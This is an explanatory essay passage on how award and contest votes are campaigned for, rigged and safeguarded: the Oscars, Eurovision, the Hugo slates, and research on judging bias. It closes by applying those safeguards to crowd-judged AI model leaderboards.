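In January 2023, Andrea Riseborough received an Oscar nomination for best actress after a cheap campaign for her role in *To Leslie*, a small independent film that had taken only about $27,000 at the box office. Neither the Screen Actors Guild nor BAFTA, the British film academy, had nominated her. According to The Nation's *Academy Fight Song*, critics praised the film but few people talked about it until influential supporters took it up.

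The supporters probably changed that result. The film had almost no audience, the usual early signs of a nomination were missing, and a nomination takes only a couple of hundred votes. But the performance had won good reviews, and the supporters may simply have persuaded other actors to watch it.

The Academy reviewed the campaign and let the nomination stand. Fortune (2023) reported that the Academy's chief executive, Bill Kramer, said some social media and outreach tactics had caused concern and that the Academy was dealing with those responsible directly. Michelle Yeoh won the award. The Academy then announced what it called its "most significant overhaul" of the campaign rules, according to AwardsWatch's *Academy sets new campaign rules, deadlines, voting for 96th Oscars*. The article also mentioned private parties for Tom Cruise and the Academy president's public endorsement of Yeoh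 as reasons for the change.

### Limits on reaching voters

The new rules banned some informal campaigning. Studios may not fund, organise or endorse private Oscar gatherings before final voting ends. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences explained that the ban also covers encouraging clients to attend them.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Campaign Promotional Regulations for the 97th Academy Awards* (2024) are very specific about what remains:

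- Promotional emails must go through an approved mailing company, with no more than one a week to each member for each film.
- The emails may not contain reviews, praise, personal pleas or any explanation of how the votes are counted.
- A studio may hold up to four screenings with a celebrity host before nominations and none afterwards.
- Food and drink are allowed at screenings before nominations, but not sit-down meals. After nominations, all hospitality stops until voting ends.
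- Members may praise a film and encourage others to see it, but they may not lobby for votes or reveal their own.

The Academy can respond to violations by cutting off a studio's mailing rights, disqualifying a film, withdrawing a nomination or expelling a member. It has sometimes punished the campaigner but not the film. In 2010 a producer of *The Hurt Locker* emailed voters asking them to support it over "a $500 million film", meaning *Avatar*. The Academy barred the producer from the ceremony, but *The Hurt Locker* stayed in the running and won Best Picture.

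None of these rules caps spending, so a studio can still buy magazine covers and send its stars round the festivals. The Academy acknowledges in its regulations that it can't control events that aren't held for its members. The rules mainly keep direct pressure and gifts away from voters. They also allow a small film the same weekly email as a large one, though its campaign must still pay to send it.

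### Making voters watch the films

In April 2025 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* (2025) introduced a requirement that members watch every nominee in a category before voting on its winner. In most categories, the Academy had previously only encouraged this.

For example, suppose 3,000 voters have seen both film A and film B, and they prefer B by 1,650 to 1,350. Another 1,000 have seen only A, which had the bigger campaign, and they all vote for it. A wins by 2,350 to 1,650, although most voters who saw both films preferred B. If the voters who saw only A have to abstain, B wins. If they have to watch B before voting, some of them may change their minds.

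The Academy can check what members stream on its private viewing site. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), members fill in a form for films they saw elsewhere. Michigan Public (2025) called the form essentially an honour system. Even a streaming record does not prove that anyone paid attention to the film.

The rule applies one category at a time, so a member who has missed a documentary can still vote for best actor. TheWrap's *New Oscars Rule* suggested that the rule could produce more surprise winners but also fewer voters, since around 40 features and 15 shorts are nominated in a normal year. The rule doesn't apply to the general nomination round, because making everyone watch every eligible film would be impractical. It therefore wouldn't have affected the Riseborough campaign for a nomination.

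The 2026 awards were the first under the requirement. One year's winners can't show whether it worked, because the Academy doesn't publish vote totals and nobody knows who would have won under the old rule. The Academy has kept to the idea. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) requires anyone voting in the final round for visual effects to watch a three-minute reel for each film, showing shots before and after the effects were added. The changes to the campaign rules that year were minor, such as allowing two moderators instead of one at pre-nomination discussions.

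### Eurovision and state-backed promotion

In the Eurovision final, each country's professional jury and its viewers separately give 12 points to their favourite song, 10 to the next, and 8 down to 1 to the eight after that. Viewers can't vote for their own country. A song that comes first with a country's viewers gets 12 points whether it won by ten votes or ten thousand, so a committed minority can win a song the full 12 points if everyone else's votes are widely spread.

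At Eurovision in May 2025, Israel came first in the public vote with 297 points but received only 60 from the juries. Austria, with 178 from the public and 258 from the juries, won by 436 to 357. Some broadcasters complained about how Israel's entry had been promoted. The BBC's *Eurovision changes rules after Israel voting controversy* mentions reports that an Israeli government agency had paid for adverts and used state social media accounts to ask people to vote for the song. The fan site ESCXTRA (2025) reported that the fact-checking unit of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which runs the contest, found that the government had heavily sponsored online promotion.

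These reports describe the campaign but don't establish how many votes it won. Viewers may have voted for Israel out of political sympathy without seeing an advert, or because they liked the song. Ukraine received 439 points from the public in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, which suggests that sympathy can win an entry many points. To estimate the effect of the adverts, the EBU would need to compare voting in places where people saw many adverts with voting in similar places where they saw few, using either countries or regions within them.

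There is better evidence that hearing a song beforehand helps it. Eurovision has had two semi-finals since 2008, and for years each competing country voted in only one of them, so its viewers probably knew some finalists better than others. In 2012 the psychologist Diarmuid Verrier found that songs tended to get more points in the final from countries that had voted in their semi-final.

That is a much fairer test than comparing popular songs with unpopular ones, because both groups of countries judged the same song, with the same singer and staging. But semi-final viewers hear the song and see the performance, whereas an advert may contain only a request for votes. Verrier's result makes it plausible that promotion works, but it doesn't show what a particular advertising campaign achieved.

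### Fewer votes and more jurors

Under rules the EBU announced in November 2025, broadcasters and artists may still promote their songs, but they may not take part in outside campaigns that could influence the result, according to ESCToday's *EBU to introduce major changes to the Eurovision voting rules*. The EBU can punish broadcasters and artists who break this rule, but it can't punish a government that campaigns without their help. ESC Insight (2025) noted that the EBU hadn't disclosed the penalties, which makes it hard to judge how much they would deter anyone.

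The maximum number of votes fell from 20 to 10 for each payment method. Suppose casual viewers in a country give their favourite song 5,000 votes. Under the old limit, campaigners for another song could match that by recruiting 250 fans to cast 20 votes each. They would now need 500 fans. The new limit does little about adverts that persuade thousands of people to vote a few times each. Someone with two bank cards may also be able to cast twice as many votes, because the limit applies to each payment method.

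Juries returned to the Eurovision semi-finals, where the public alone had chosen the finalists since 2023, and now provide about half the points. Each jury grew from five members to seven, with at least two aged 18 to 25. ESCBeat's *EBU Introduces Rules Change Ahead of Eurovision 2026* (2025) reported that jurors must also sign a formal declaration about how they will vote. The EBU (2025) said it would also strengthen its technical checks for coordinated and fraudulent voting.

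Giving juries half the points at Eurovision limits how much a public campaign can help a song. In 2025, Israel would have won on the public vote alone. But juries have their own biases, and a campaign could lobby seven jurors more easily than a whole country's viewers.

The new rules didn't settle the wider dispute over Israel's participation. In December 2025 the broadcasters of Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands and Slovenia withdrew from the 2026 contest, and Iceland's followed. It is hard to test the rules by comparing the 2025 and 2026 results, because the songs were different and many of the viewers most opposed to Israel's participation had lost their vote or had reason to stay away.

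### The Hugo slates of 2015

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention choose the Hugo Award winners in two rounds. In 2015 each member could nominate up to five works in a category, and the five works with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists and could rank "No Award" above any of them. People who didn't plan to attend could buy a cheaper supporting membership and vote from home.

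Science fiction fans read widely and their nominations are scattered, so a small fraction of voters could make a work a finalist. Two related groups, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, took advantage of this in 2015. They complained that the awards favoured literary and politically progressive work, and each published a slate, a list of works for its supporters to nominate. A few hundred people voting largely alike filled most of the ballot, including every place in several categories.

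The slates clearly affected the list of finalists, since they were public and the convention released the nomination counts. In the final vote, they mostly had the opposite effect from the one their organisers wanted. Nearly 6,000 people voted, a record at the time. In five categories where every finalist had come from the slates, voters chose "No Award", which had won only five times in the award's history before then. The only slate nominee to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which probably would have won without the slates.

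The slates still did harm. Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, which won best novel, missed the original list of finalists and got in only because an author on the slates withdrew. In the five categories that ended with no award, voters could reject the slates but had no other works to choose from.

### A counting rule that splits a slate's votes

Members responded by changing the way they count nominations. They approved a method called E Pluribus Hugo in 2015, confirmed it in 2016 as their rules require, and first used it in 2017. Each ballot has one point, divided equally among the works on it that are still in the running. The count then goes in rounds:

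1. Add up every work's points and find the two works with the fewest.
2. Of those two, eliminate the one that appears on fewer ballots.
3. Give the eliminated work's share of each ballot to the other works on it, and repeat until only the finalists are left.

Suppose 100 people nominate works for three places. Of the 35 who follow a slate, 30 list S1, S2 and S3, four list only S1 and S2, and one lists only S1. The other 65 each name one favourite, either A, B or C.

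| Work | Ballots | Points at first | Points after S3 goes | Points after S2 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 35 | 13 | 18 | 35 |
| S2 | 34 | 12 | 17 | – |
| S3 | 30 | 10 | – | – |
| A | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| B | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Under the old rule, S1, S2 and S3 would take all three places. Under the new one, S2 and S3 have the fewest points at first, and S3 is eliminated because it appears on fewer ballots. S1 and S2 share its points but still have the fewest, so S2 is eliminated next. In the last round, C loses to B. The finalists are S1, A and B, so about a third of the voters get a third of the places.

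The method's main attraction is that nobody has to decide who is voting honestly. It is not designed to keep a slate off the ballot altogether, and it works less well than in the example if ordinary voters' lists overlap, because their points get split too. A slate's organisers can respond by recommending only one work per category. That work may become a finalist, but the others will be on the ballot on their own merits.

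No slate has taken over the ballot since 2017 the way the Puppies did in 2015. The counting method probably helped. But the number of finalists also rose from five to six in 2017, and the Puppies' campaign was already losing momentum, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

### The ballots removed in 2024

E Pluribus Hugo applies only to nominations, and in 2024 somebody tried to buy votes in the final round. That July, the convention in Glasgow announced that it had thrown out 377 ballots, about a tenth of those cast, because they appeared to be part of an effort to make one finalist win. Some of the voters had obviously false names. One group's surnames differed only in the first letter, which ran through the alphabet, and another group's names were translations of consecutive numbers. The administrators had also received a report that at least one person had refunded the membership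 fees of people who confirmed they had voted as asked.

The administrators found no evidence that the finalist knew about this. They left the finalist on the ballot, and it didn't win. The cheapest membership was about £45, so the votes would have cost around £17,000, which evidently didn't deter the person. Using false names was careless. The same number of real people, paid in cash to vote under their own names, would have been much harder to find.

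### Getting on the ballot and winning

These campaigns succeeded most clearly in nomination rounds, where support for their rivals was split among many candidates. A few hundred people could fill the Hugo ballot, and a smaller number could get Riseborough nominated. Final rounds were harder to capture because voters chose among a few well-publicised candidates and could vote against a campaign they disliked, as many Hugo voters did.

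Some campaigning, such as festival tours, private screenings and magazine covers, only gets a film watched. Similarly, the download counts in the Music Lab experiment had more effect on which songs people tried than on whether they kept them. Attention can still decide an award if voters don't watch everything, and the Academy's viewing requirement is meant to reduce this advantage. In the case of the Hugo slates and the 2024 ballots, however, the votes were settled before anyone compared the candidates, so making those voters read every finalist would probably not have changed their votes.

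## What research on judges and juries shows about bias and its remedies

Judges who watch every candidate and want only to pick the best can still be influenced by things unrelated to quality. Studies have linked expert panels' verdicts to running order, musicians' gestures and skaters' nationality. The clearest evidence comes from contests that drew lots for the running order, because a random draw gives strong and weak performers the same chance of a good slot.

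### The luck of the draw

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium attracts about 85 pianists or 40 violinists at a time. In the years that researchers studied, the organisers drew the playing order by lot before the first round and kept it to the end. Twelve finalists then played, two each evening.

Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, found that the final ranking depended on the day a musician played, especially in the piano contests. Those who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, and those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Glejser and Heyndels (2001), in *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions*, found that musicians in the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 had an advantage if they played later in the week or second on a given evening.

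*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) attributes the advantage of playing later in the week to the set piece, a concerto written for the competition. Each finalist had a week to learn it, and it was new to the judges too. The judges probably grew used to the music during the week and marked later finalists less severely.

The draw also affected careers. Successful pianists tend to have finished high in the competition, which could mean either that a high rank helps a career or that the jury picked the best pianists. *Expert opinion and compensation* (Ginsburgh and van Ours, 2002) uses the draw to separate these explanations, because it changed a pianist's rank without changing the pianist's ability. The paper first predicts each finalist's rank from the draw, then checks whether the finalists with better predicted ranks had more success later.

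Ginsburgh reports results for 132 piano finalists from 1952 to 1991. Twelve critics each rated the pianists from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 48 points. In a plain comparison, finishing one place higher was associated with about 1.5 more points. In the two-step calculation, the estimated gain was about 2.4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 1.3. At that rate, finishing first instead of sixth would add about 12 points, for a reason unrelated to how well the pianist played.

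One weakness of the estimate is that its first step used gender as well as the draw to predict rank. If critics or record companies treated women differently, some of the 2.4 points would reflect that treatment rather than the competition result. The evidence for an order effect doesn't depend on this step.

### Why later performers score higher

Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, found that scores also rose steadily with a contestant's place in the running order in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. These contests involve no unfamiliar concerto, which suggests that the concerto is not the whole explanation. In skating, the advantage can compound because skaters who do well in the first round perform later in the second.

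Bruine de Bruin also compared Eurovision judges who gave all their marks at the end of the show with judges who gave them after each song. Later songs did better under both systems, so forgetting the early songs is unlikely to be the main cause. Judges may compare each act with the ones before it and notice mostly what is new. In a contest between skilled performers, the new features are usually good ones.

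Dan Ariely, a decision scientist quoted in Marris (2005), *Compete last, finish first*, expected the pattern to fail where faults stand out more than merits, because each new act would then draw attention to new faults. The direction of the effect does vary. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that expert judges in the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off* favoured the first dish, even though they didn't know who had made it. Judges on other English-language versions of the show also favoured the first dish.

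Another explanation is that judges avoid extreme marks until they know how good or bad the field is. They therefore mark excellent early performers too low and poor ones too high. Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2015), in *A theory-based intervention to prevent calibration effects in serial sport performance evaluations*, tested a remedy based on this idea. They asked 57 handball coaches to grade 20 videos of young players, in a new random order for each coach. About half the coaches first watched the two best and two worst performances from an earlier test.

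| Share of grades that were the best or worst possible | First ten videos | Last ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Dribbling, no preview | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Dribbling, with preview | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Gymnastics, no preview | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Gymnastics, with preview | 11.5% | 10.8% |

The preview apparently helped the coaches use the whole scale from the start. But the counts are tiny (the 1.3% in the first row is two grades out of 150), and Fasold and colleagues measured how often coaches used extreme grades, not whether they ranked the players more accurately.

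Most contests rely on a random draw instead. A draw gives everyone the same chance of a good place, but whoever draws a bad one is still at a disadvantage. Giving each judge a separate random order works much better. Suppose a contest has 20 songs and going last instead of first is worth 2.4 places. With one order for all judges, the draw typically moves a song about 0.7 of a place up or down. If 100 judges each heard the songs in a separate random order, the advantages and disadvantages would nearly cancel out, and the typical shift would fall to about 0.07 of a place. This requires judges to watch recordings rather than a live show.

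### Are experts better than the public?

*Expert Judgment versus Public Opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2003) used order effects to compare experts with the public at Eurovision without first deciding which song was best. Because the performance order is drawn at random, the group whose votes depend less on it is, in that respect, the better judge.

The first analysis covered the 41 international finals from 1957 to 1997, all decided by juries. In a field of 20, a late song finished about 2.3 places higher than an early one, after adjusting for the country, the host and the type of act. The opening song was an exception and did about as well as the last.

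Haan and colleagues then studied 70 national finals, the shows in which countries choose their Eurovision entries. Viewers decided 26 of them by telephone and juries decided the rest. In the telephone votes, the song performed last finished about two and a half places above the song performed first in a field of 11. The effect was significantly smaller with juries, and they concluded that experts were the better judges of quality.

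That conclusion is too strong for the data. The juries and the viewers judged different songs in different countries, and nine of the 26 telephone votes took place in Britain. It is also doubtful that the jurors at the international finals were experts. According to the paper's appendix, the organisers decided in 1966 that juries should represent the public, and in 1988 barred people with an interest in the music industry.

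Among the winners alone, there is hardly any difference between juries and telephone votes. On a scale from 0 for the first song of the night to 1 for the last, the average winner sang at 0.609 in the jury contests and 0.641 in the telephone votes. Both are later than the 0.5 expected by chance, but with so few contests, the gap of 0.032 between them could easily be luck.

*Order effects in the results of song contests* (Antipov and Pokryshevskaya, 2017) used better data. From 2009 to 2012, juries and viewers voted on the same Eurovision finalists, and the running order was still random. The correlation between a later slot and a better result was 0.14 for juries and 0.21 for viewers. With only 101 songs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

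The same researchers found a clear order effect among professional judges at New Wave, a contest for young pop singers where judges hold up a score card after each song. Across 576 results, performing last rather than first improved a singer's standing by about 19% of the length of the ranking.

They suggest that Eurovision juries, who vote on a dress rehearsal, should hear the songs in reverse order. If juries and viewers favour late songs about equally and each control half the result, the two biases would largely cancel out. Nobody seems to have tried this. Since 2013, Eurovision's producers have set the running order to make a better show.

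Classical music competitions allow another comparison, because juries and audiences hear the same finalists in the same hall. *Do Experts and Laypersons Differ?* (Asmat, Borowiecki and Law, 2023) examines 370 competitions in which both gave prizes. The jury and audience chose the same musician in 38% of them. With five or six finalists in a typical competition, they would agree about 18% of the time by chance. In another 14% of competitions, the audience's favourite was someone the jury had not ranked.

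Women were about four percentage points less likely than comparable men to win the jury's first prize, and musicians from the host country were about eight points less likely than foreigners. Asmat and colleagues found no such gap in the audience prizes. Winning the audience prize predicted later competition success in some of their analyses, but winning the jury's first prize did not.

This doesn't establish that audiences judge music better than juries do. Musicians who have won a major first prize have less need to enter more competitions, and those who do may choose harder ones, so future wins are a poor measure of a jury's foresight. These audiences were also full of devoted concertgoers, which made them more like Arena's early hobbyists than the general public.

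Expert panels may be better at choosing a shortlist than a winner. Ginsburgh compared 14 winners of the Booker Prize, a British award for novels, with the other books on their shortlists by counting how many editions of each came out between 11 and 20 years later. Only three winners had more editions than every other book on their shortlist, and two tied for the most. Picking a shortlisted book at random would have found the most reprinted one about two or three times in 14. Editions are a crude measure of literary quality, and Ginsburgh did not compare the shortlists with books the judges had rejected.

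### Judging music with the sound off

Voters on model leaderboards respond to an answer's appearance as well as its content. In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay found that music judges also seem to be influenced by how a performance looks. Tsay gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical competitions and asked them to guess the winner. Some heard only the sound, some saw silent video, and some had both.

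People who watched silent video guessed best, although most people expected sound to be the best guide. Professional musicians did no better than novices. In one experiment reported in *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026), 103 professionals were right 47% of the time with silent video and 26% with sound alone. Reducing the video to moving outlines barely lowered the score, so clothes and looks can't have been the main clue.

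In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the experiment with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and found the same pattern, though weaker. In a further test, they used different excerpts and asked people to choose between the winner and the runner-up. In another, they paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds.

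| Experiment | Chance | Sound only | Sound and video | Silent video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, 185 novices | 33% | 29% | 35% | 46% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips, 375 people | 33% | 30% | 36% | 39% |
| Mehr and colleagues, new clips, 300 people | 50% | 45% | 43% | 51% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winners against early losers, 150 people | 50% | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| Vogt and colleagues, violinists, 104 people | 33% | 35% | 38% | 51% |

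When the performers differed widely in ability, sound was clearly the better guide and silent video was useless. Mehr and colleagues suspect that some of Tsay's clips happened to show more visual flair, or gave away the winner through camera work or an excited audience.

Vogt and colleagues answered part of this objection by matching the music, camera angle and camera movement in clips from four violin competitions. Participants again identified the winners most often from silent video. But the study covered only four competitions, and adding participants makes the result for those violinists more precise without showing that it would hold for others. The same limit applies to Tsay's ten sets and the five pairs in Mehr's last experiment.

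In all these studies, an answer counts as "correct" if it matches the original jury's decision. If people can pick the winner from silent video, the jury may have judged more by sight than by sound, or good players may move with more assurance. The results are consistent with both explanations. They also fit Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors, in which the crowd gave presentation more weight than differences in quality that took effort to detect.

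### Hiding the judges' names

Judges can also favor competitors from their own country. *Nonparametric tests of the unbiasedness of Olympic figure skating judgements* (1996) reported strong evidence of a small national bias that changed little over the years. The bias seemed larger for skaters with a chance of a medal, whose marks mattered most.

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. This was meant to make deals worthless, because a judge who had promised a vote could no longer prove how they had voted. But it also prevented journalists and fans from spotting biased judges.

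The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested the reform's effect in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014). The marks no longer carried judges' names, but each panel's members were still public, so Zitzewitz compared the marks of skaters who had a judge from their own country on the panel with those of skaters who didn't. The difference, which includes both the judge's own generosity and any votes the judge won from colleagues, grew slightly after the reform.

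Anonymity evidently did not end favouritism, though it may not have caused the increase, because the union changed the whole scoring system in the same period. The old system counted how each judge ranked the skaters, while the new one averaged marks after dropping the highest and lowest. Without a similar sport that kept its old rules for comparison, nobody can separate the effects of these changes. In 2016 the union voted to end anonymous judging.

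Dropping the highest and lowest marks helps against one biased judge but not much against two. Suppose nine honest judges would give a skater 7.0, 7.2, 7.4, 7.6, 7.7, 7.8, 8.0, 8.2 and 8.4, for an average of 7.70. If one judge gives 10 instead of 7.7, the average rises to 7.96, or to 7.80 with the highest and lowest marks dropped. If a second judge also gives 10 instead of 7.8, the average rises to 8.20, or to 8.11 with the highest and lowest marks dropped.

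| Judges giving 10 | Gain in the plain average | Gain after dropping the highest and lowest marks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Trimming removes about three-fifths of the first judge's influence. When two judges give 10s, it throws out one 10 and counts the other in full, so a pair of judges who trade votes keep most of what they gain.

Other rules try to keep loyalty from affecting scores at all. The Queen Elisabeth Competition forbids jurors to vote for their own students or to consult one another, and each juror hands in marks separately at the end of a round. The ban on consultation keeps one forceful juror from swaying the others, but jurors can still make the same mistake independently.

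### The same wine three times

Honest judges who know nothing about the competitors may still contradict themselves. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, tested this at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008 and reported the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each year, 65 to 70 expert judges, in panels of four, tasted 30 wines at a time without knowing that three of the glasses came from the same bottle.

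Only about one judge in ten kept all three glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. When Hodgson analysed the panels, wine quality alone explained the awards in only about half of them.

Tasting 30 wines tires the palate, and each wine tastes different after a sweet wine than after a sour one. The same judges might do better with six wines and a long break. Hodgson's result is therefore better evidence about large wine competitions than about what experts can taste, but it still matters because large competitions award the medals.

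A second study by Hodgson examined 2,440 wines that were each entered in more than three of 13 American competitions. It found that 47% of them won at least one gold medal, and 84% of those gold-winning wines received no award in at least one other competition. Differences in taste between panels may explain some of the disagreement, but inconsistent judging would produce the same pattern.

Averaging judges' scores reduces this kind of error. If the judges' mistakes are independent, the average of four scores has half the random error of a single score, and the average of 16 has a quarter. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for whichever wine came last.

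### The screen at orchestra auditions

If judges respond to who is performing, organisers can hide the performer. From the 1970s, many American orchestras put a screen between the musicians and the hiring committee. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied the results in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000), which became the standard example of blind judging.

Goldin and Rouse collected audition records from eight major orchestras, covering about 7,000 musicians. In a direct comparison, women did worse on average behind a screen than in open auditions. Goldin and Rouse suspected that screens had drawn in more women, including weaker players who wouldn't otherwise have applied. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both ways and asked whether the same woman did better, relative to men, when the committee couldn't see her.

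By this method, the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by about 50% and made her several times more likely to win a final round. But it appeared to hurt women in the semi-finals. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged this and warned that some of their estimates had large margins of error, but judged that the evidence as a whole favoured the screen.

In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the study's evidence was too weak to justify its fame. Pallesen stressed that women did worse behind the screen in the direct comparison. Gelman found no solid support in the tables for the 50% figure or for the much larger effect in finals.

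The direct comparison is a weak objection because it doesn't separate the screen's effect from changes in who applied. The complaint about precision is valid, since few musicians auditioned both ways and a handful of results could change the answer. Orchestras that chose to use screens may also have been fairer to women in other ways. The study makes it plausible that the screen helped, but doesn't establish how much.

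The effect of a screen on the judges is much less doubtful. A committee that can't see a violinist can't be swayed by her sex, gestures or face, provided nothing else reveals them. The Music Lab experiment supports the general point, since hiding the download counts made the song market less unequal.

### Telling jurors to forget

Trial judges often can't keep prejudicial information from jurors, who have already read it in the news. In *The Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Juror Verdicts* (1999), Nancy Steblay and colleagues pooled 44 tests with 5,755 participants. People who had seen negative coverage of a defendant were more likely to favour conviction, with an average correlation of 0.16. If half the participants saw the coverage and half voted to convict, 58% of those who saw it would vote to convict, compared with 42% of those who didn't.

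Most of these people were mock jurors, who read or watched a short version of a trial and whose verdicts had no consequences. Real jurors hear days of evidence, which may weaken the effect of earlier news coverage. But the effect was larger in studies that used real coverage and people eligible for jury service, so mock-jury studies may not overstate it.

The usual remedy is for the judge to tell jurors to ignore the information. In 2006, Steblay and another group of colleagues reviewed 48 studies with 8,474 participants in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. The instruction did not remove the evidence's influence, though jurors seemed to comply better when the judge explained the reason for it. The review dealt with evidence that came up in court, which jurors may find harder to dismiss than a half-remembered news story.

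In *Pretrial Publicity, Judicial Remedies, and Jury Bias* (1990), Geoffrey Kramer, Norbert Kerr and John Carroll tested whether a judge's instructions or deliberation among jurors would reduce bias from news coverage. They showed mock jurors either incriminating facts about a defendant or upsetting coverage that proved nothing. Instructions did not reduce the effect of either kind, and deliberation made the bias stronger, even though jurors could remind one another of the rules. Publicity seemed to make jurors who favoured conviction more persuasive, or harder to persuade, than those who favoured acquittal.

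A delay of several days between the coverage and the trial reduced the effect of factual coverage but not of upsetting stories. Delay is an uncertain remedy, though, because Steblay's 1999 review found that coverage had larger effects in studies with longer delays.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

The remedies deal with different errors, so a contest may need several of them. In order of the evidence that each one works against the error it targets, they are:

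1. **Blinding.** Judges can't act on what they don't know, and randomised experiments with popularity counts confirm that hiding a cue changes choices. The size of the benefit in orchestra auditions is in dispute.
2. **Random order.** The arithmetic is certain if every judge gets a separate order. A single draw for everyone makes the contest fair in advance but leaves the error in the result.
3. **Trimmed scores.** They limit what one extreme judge can do, as a matter of arithmetic, and fail against a small group. Skating's reform doesn't provide a clean test because too much else changed.
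4. **Published scores.** Hiding judges' names did not reduce favouritism in skating, which is a reason to publish them. It is only indirect evidence that publication makes judges behave better.
5. **Expert panels.** Experts notice things the public misses, but they also show order effects, contradict themselves and disagree with one another. The studies that compare them with the public point in different directions.
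6. **Instructions.** A bare order to ignore something mostly fails. Giving the reason may help.
7. **Deliberation.** In the experiment that tested it directly against publicity, it made matters worse.

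## Award and jury safeguards applied to model leaderboards

Crowd-judged leaderboards already hide the models' names until people have voted, which is the remedy with the best evidence behind it. They can also correct for simple position effects. Arena found in 2026 that people who voted during Direct Chat sessions favoured the reply on the left, so it added a term to its rating formula to remove that advantage.

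Other safeguards are less common, and smaller leaderboards have tried more of them than Arena has. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese-language site that works much like Arena but restricts entries. For *Social Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid trained judges to compare how models handle awkward social situations. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, which uses a demographically balanced panel. The French government runs Compar:IA.

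| Safeguard | What it counters | Who uses it | Main cost | Likely response by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing tests and promotion | Choosing the best of many variants, paid publicity | Arena, in part: it labels some scores preliminary | Very little | Test elsewhere |
| Limiting entries | Choosing the best of many variants, clones | FlagEval-Arena | Less feedback for small developers | Pick the best variants before entering |
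| Vote caps and voter checks | Vote rigging | Arena, FlagEval-Arena | Fewer voters, less privacy | Recruit real people |
| Minimum reading time | Attractive presentation | Experiments only | Far fewer votes | Make replies look good at a glance |
| Written reasons | Attractive presentation, careless votes | Social Arena | About $7.50 a vote | Train on the reasons |
| Mixed score | Any campaign aimed only at the public | Arena, as an option | A panel or fact-checkers | Tune for both parts |
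| Paid, randomly drawn panel | Publicity, fans, vote rigging | HUMAINE, with a balanced panel | Judges' pay | Learn the panel's tastes |
| Independent organiser | Pressure from paying customers | Compar:IA | Public money | Lobby the organiser |

### Limiting and disclosing tests

Limiting the number of entries would reduce the advantage from private testing that remains after new votes come in. If the true ratings of a developer's variants have a standard deviation of 30 points, the best of 27 will be about 60 points above average, but the best of three only about 25. Zheng and colleagues strictly limit the number of systems from each organisation and watch for unusual traffic and voting.

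But a rich developer can show all 27 variants to its own paid testers and enter the best three. If those testers have the same tastes as the leaderboard's voters, the developer loses almost nothing under the limit. A university that depends on the leaderboard's free votes would lose more. A strict limit could therefore widen the gap between large and small developers.

Publishing the number of variants tested avoids that problem. Developers could still do most of their testing elsewhere, but readers would know how many chances each developer had on the leaderboard.

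Promotion is harder to disclose. Under its policy, Arena doesn't ask developers to report paid promotion, but it could require them to list paid posts and their dates, which would help researchers compare votes before and after a campaign. The rule wouldn't cover fans who promote a model without being paid, and it would be hard to apply to employees posting from personal accounts.

### Checking voters without driving them away

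A daily vote cap does little to stop a rigger who can wait. In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, moving a model from second place to first took about 45,000 battles. If each account could enter 50 battles a day, a rigger would need 900 accounts to finish in one day but only 30 to finish in a month. With a limit of 50 battles a month, the rigger would need 900 accounts to finish in a month. That limit would affect few honest voters, since Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average.

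Any such cap requires the site to recognise returning voters. Compar:IA doesn't require accounts, because Termignon and colleagues wanted people with no technical knowledge to be able to start at once. It keeps only short-term session identifiers. The government expects more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026 through a national digital-skills course. A class of 30 on one school network could look much like one person rigging votes with 30 accounts.

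A leaderboard could let anyone vote but count only verified voters' votes in its main ranking. That ranking would then be based on fewer votes, possibly from a less typical group of voters. Verification also doesn't show whether a real person is voting honestly.

### Reading both replies and explaining the choice

The Academy's viewing rule deals with people who vote without seeing every film. Arena already shows each voter both replies but can't tell whether the voter has read them. The average reply in Caoui's 2025 data was roughly 750 English words long, so reading two at 240 words a minute takes about six minutes.

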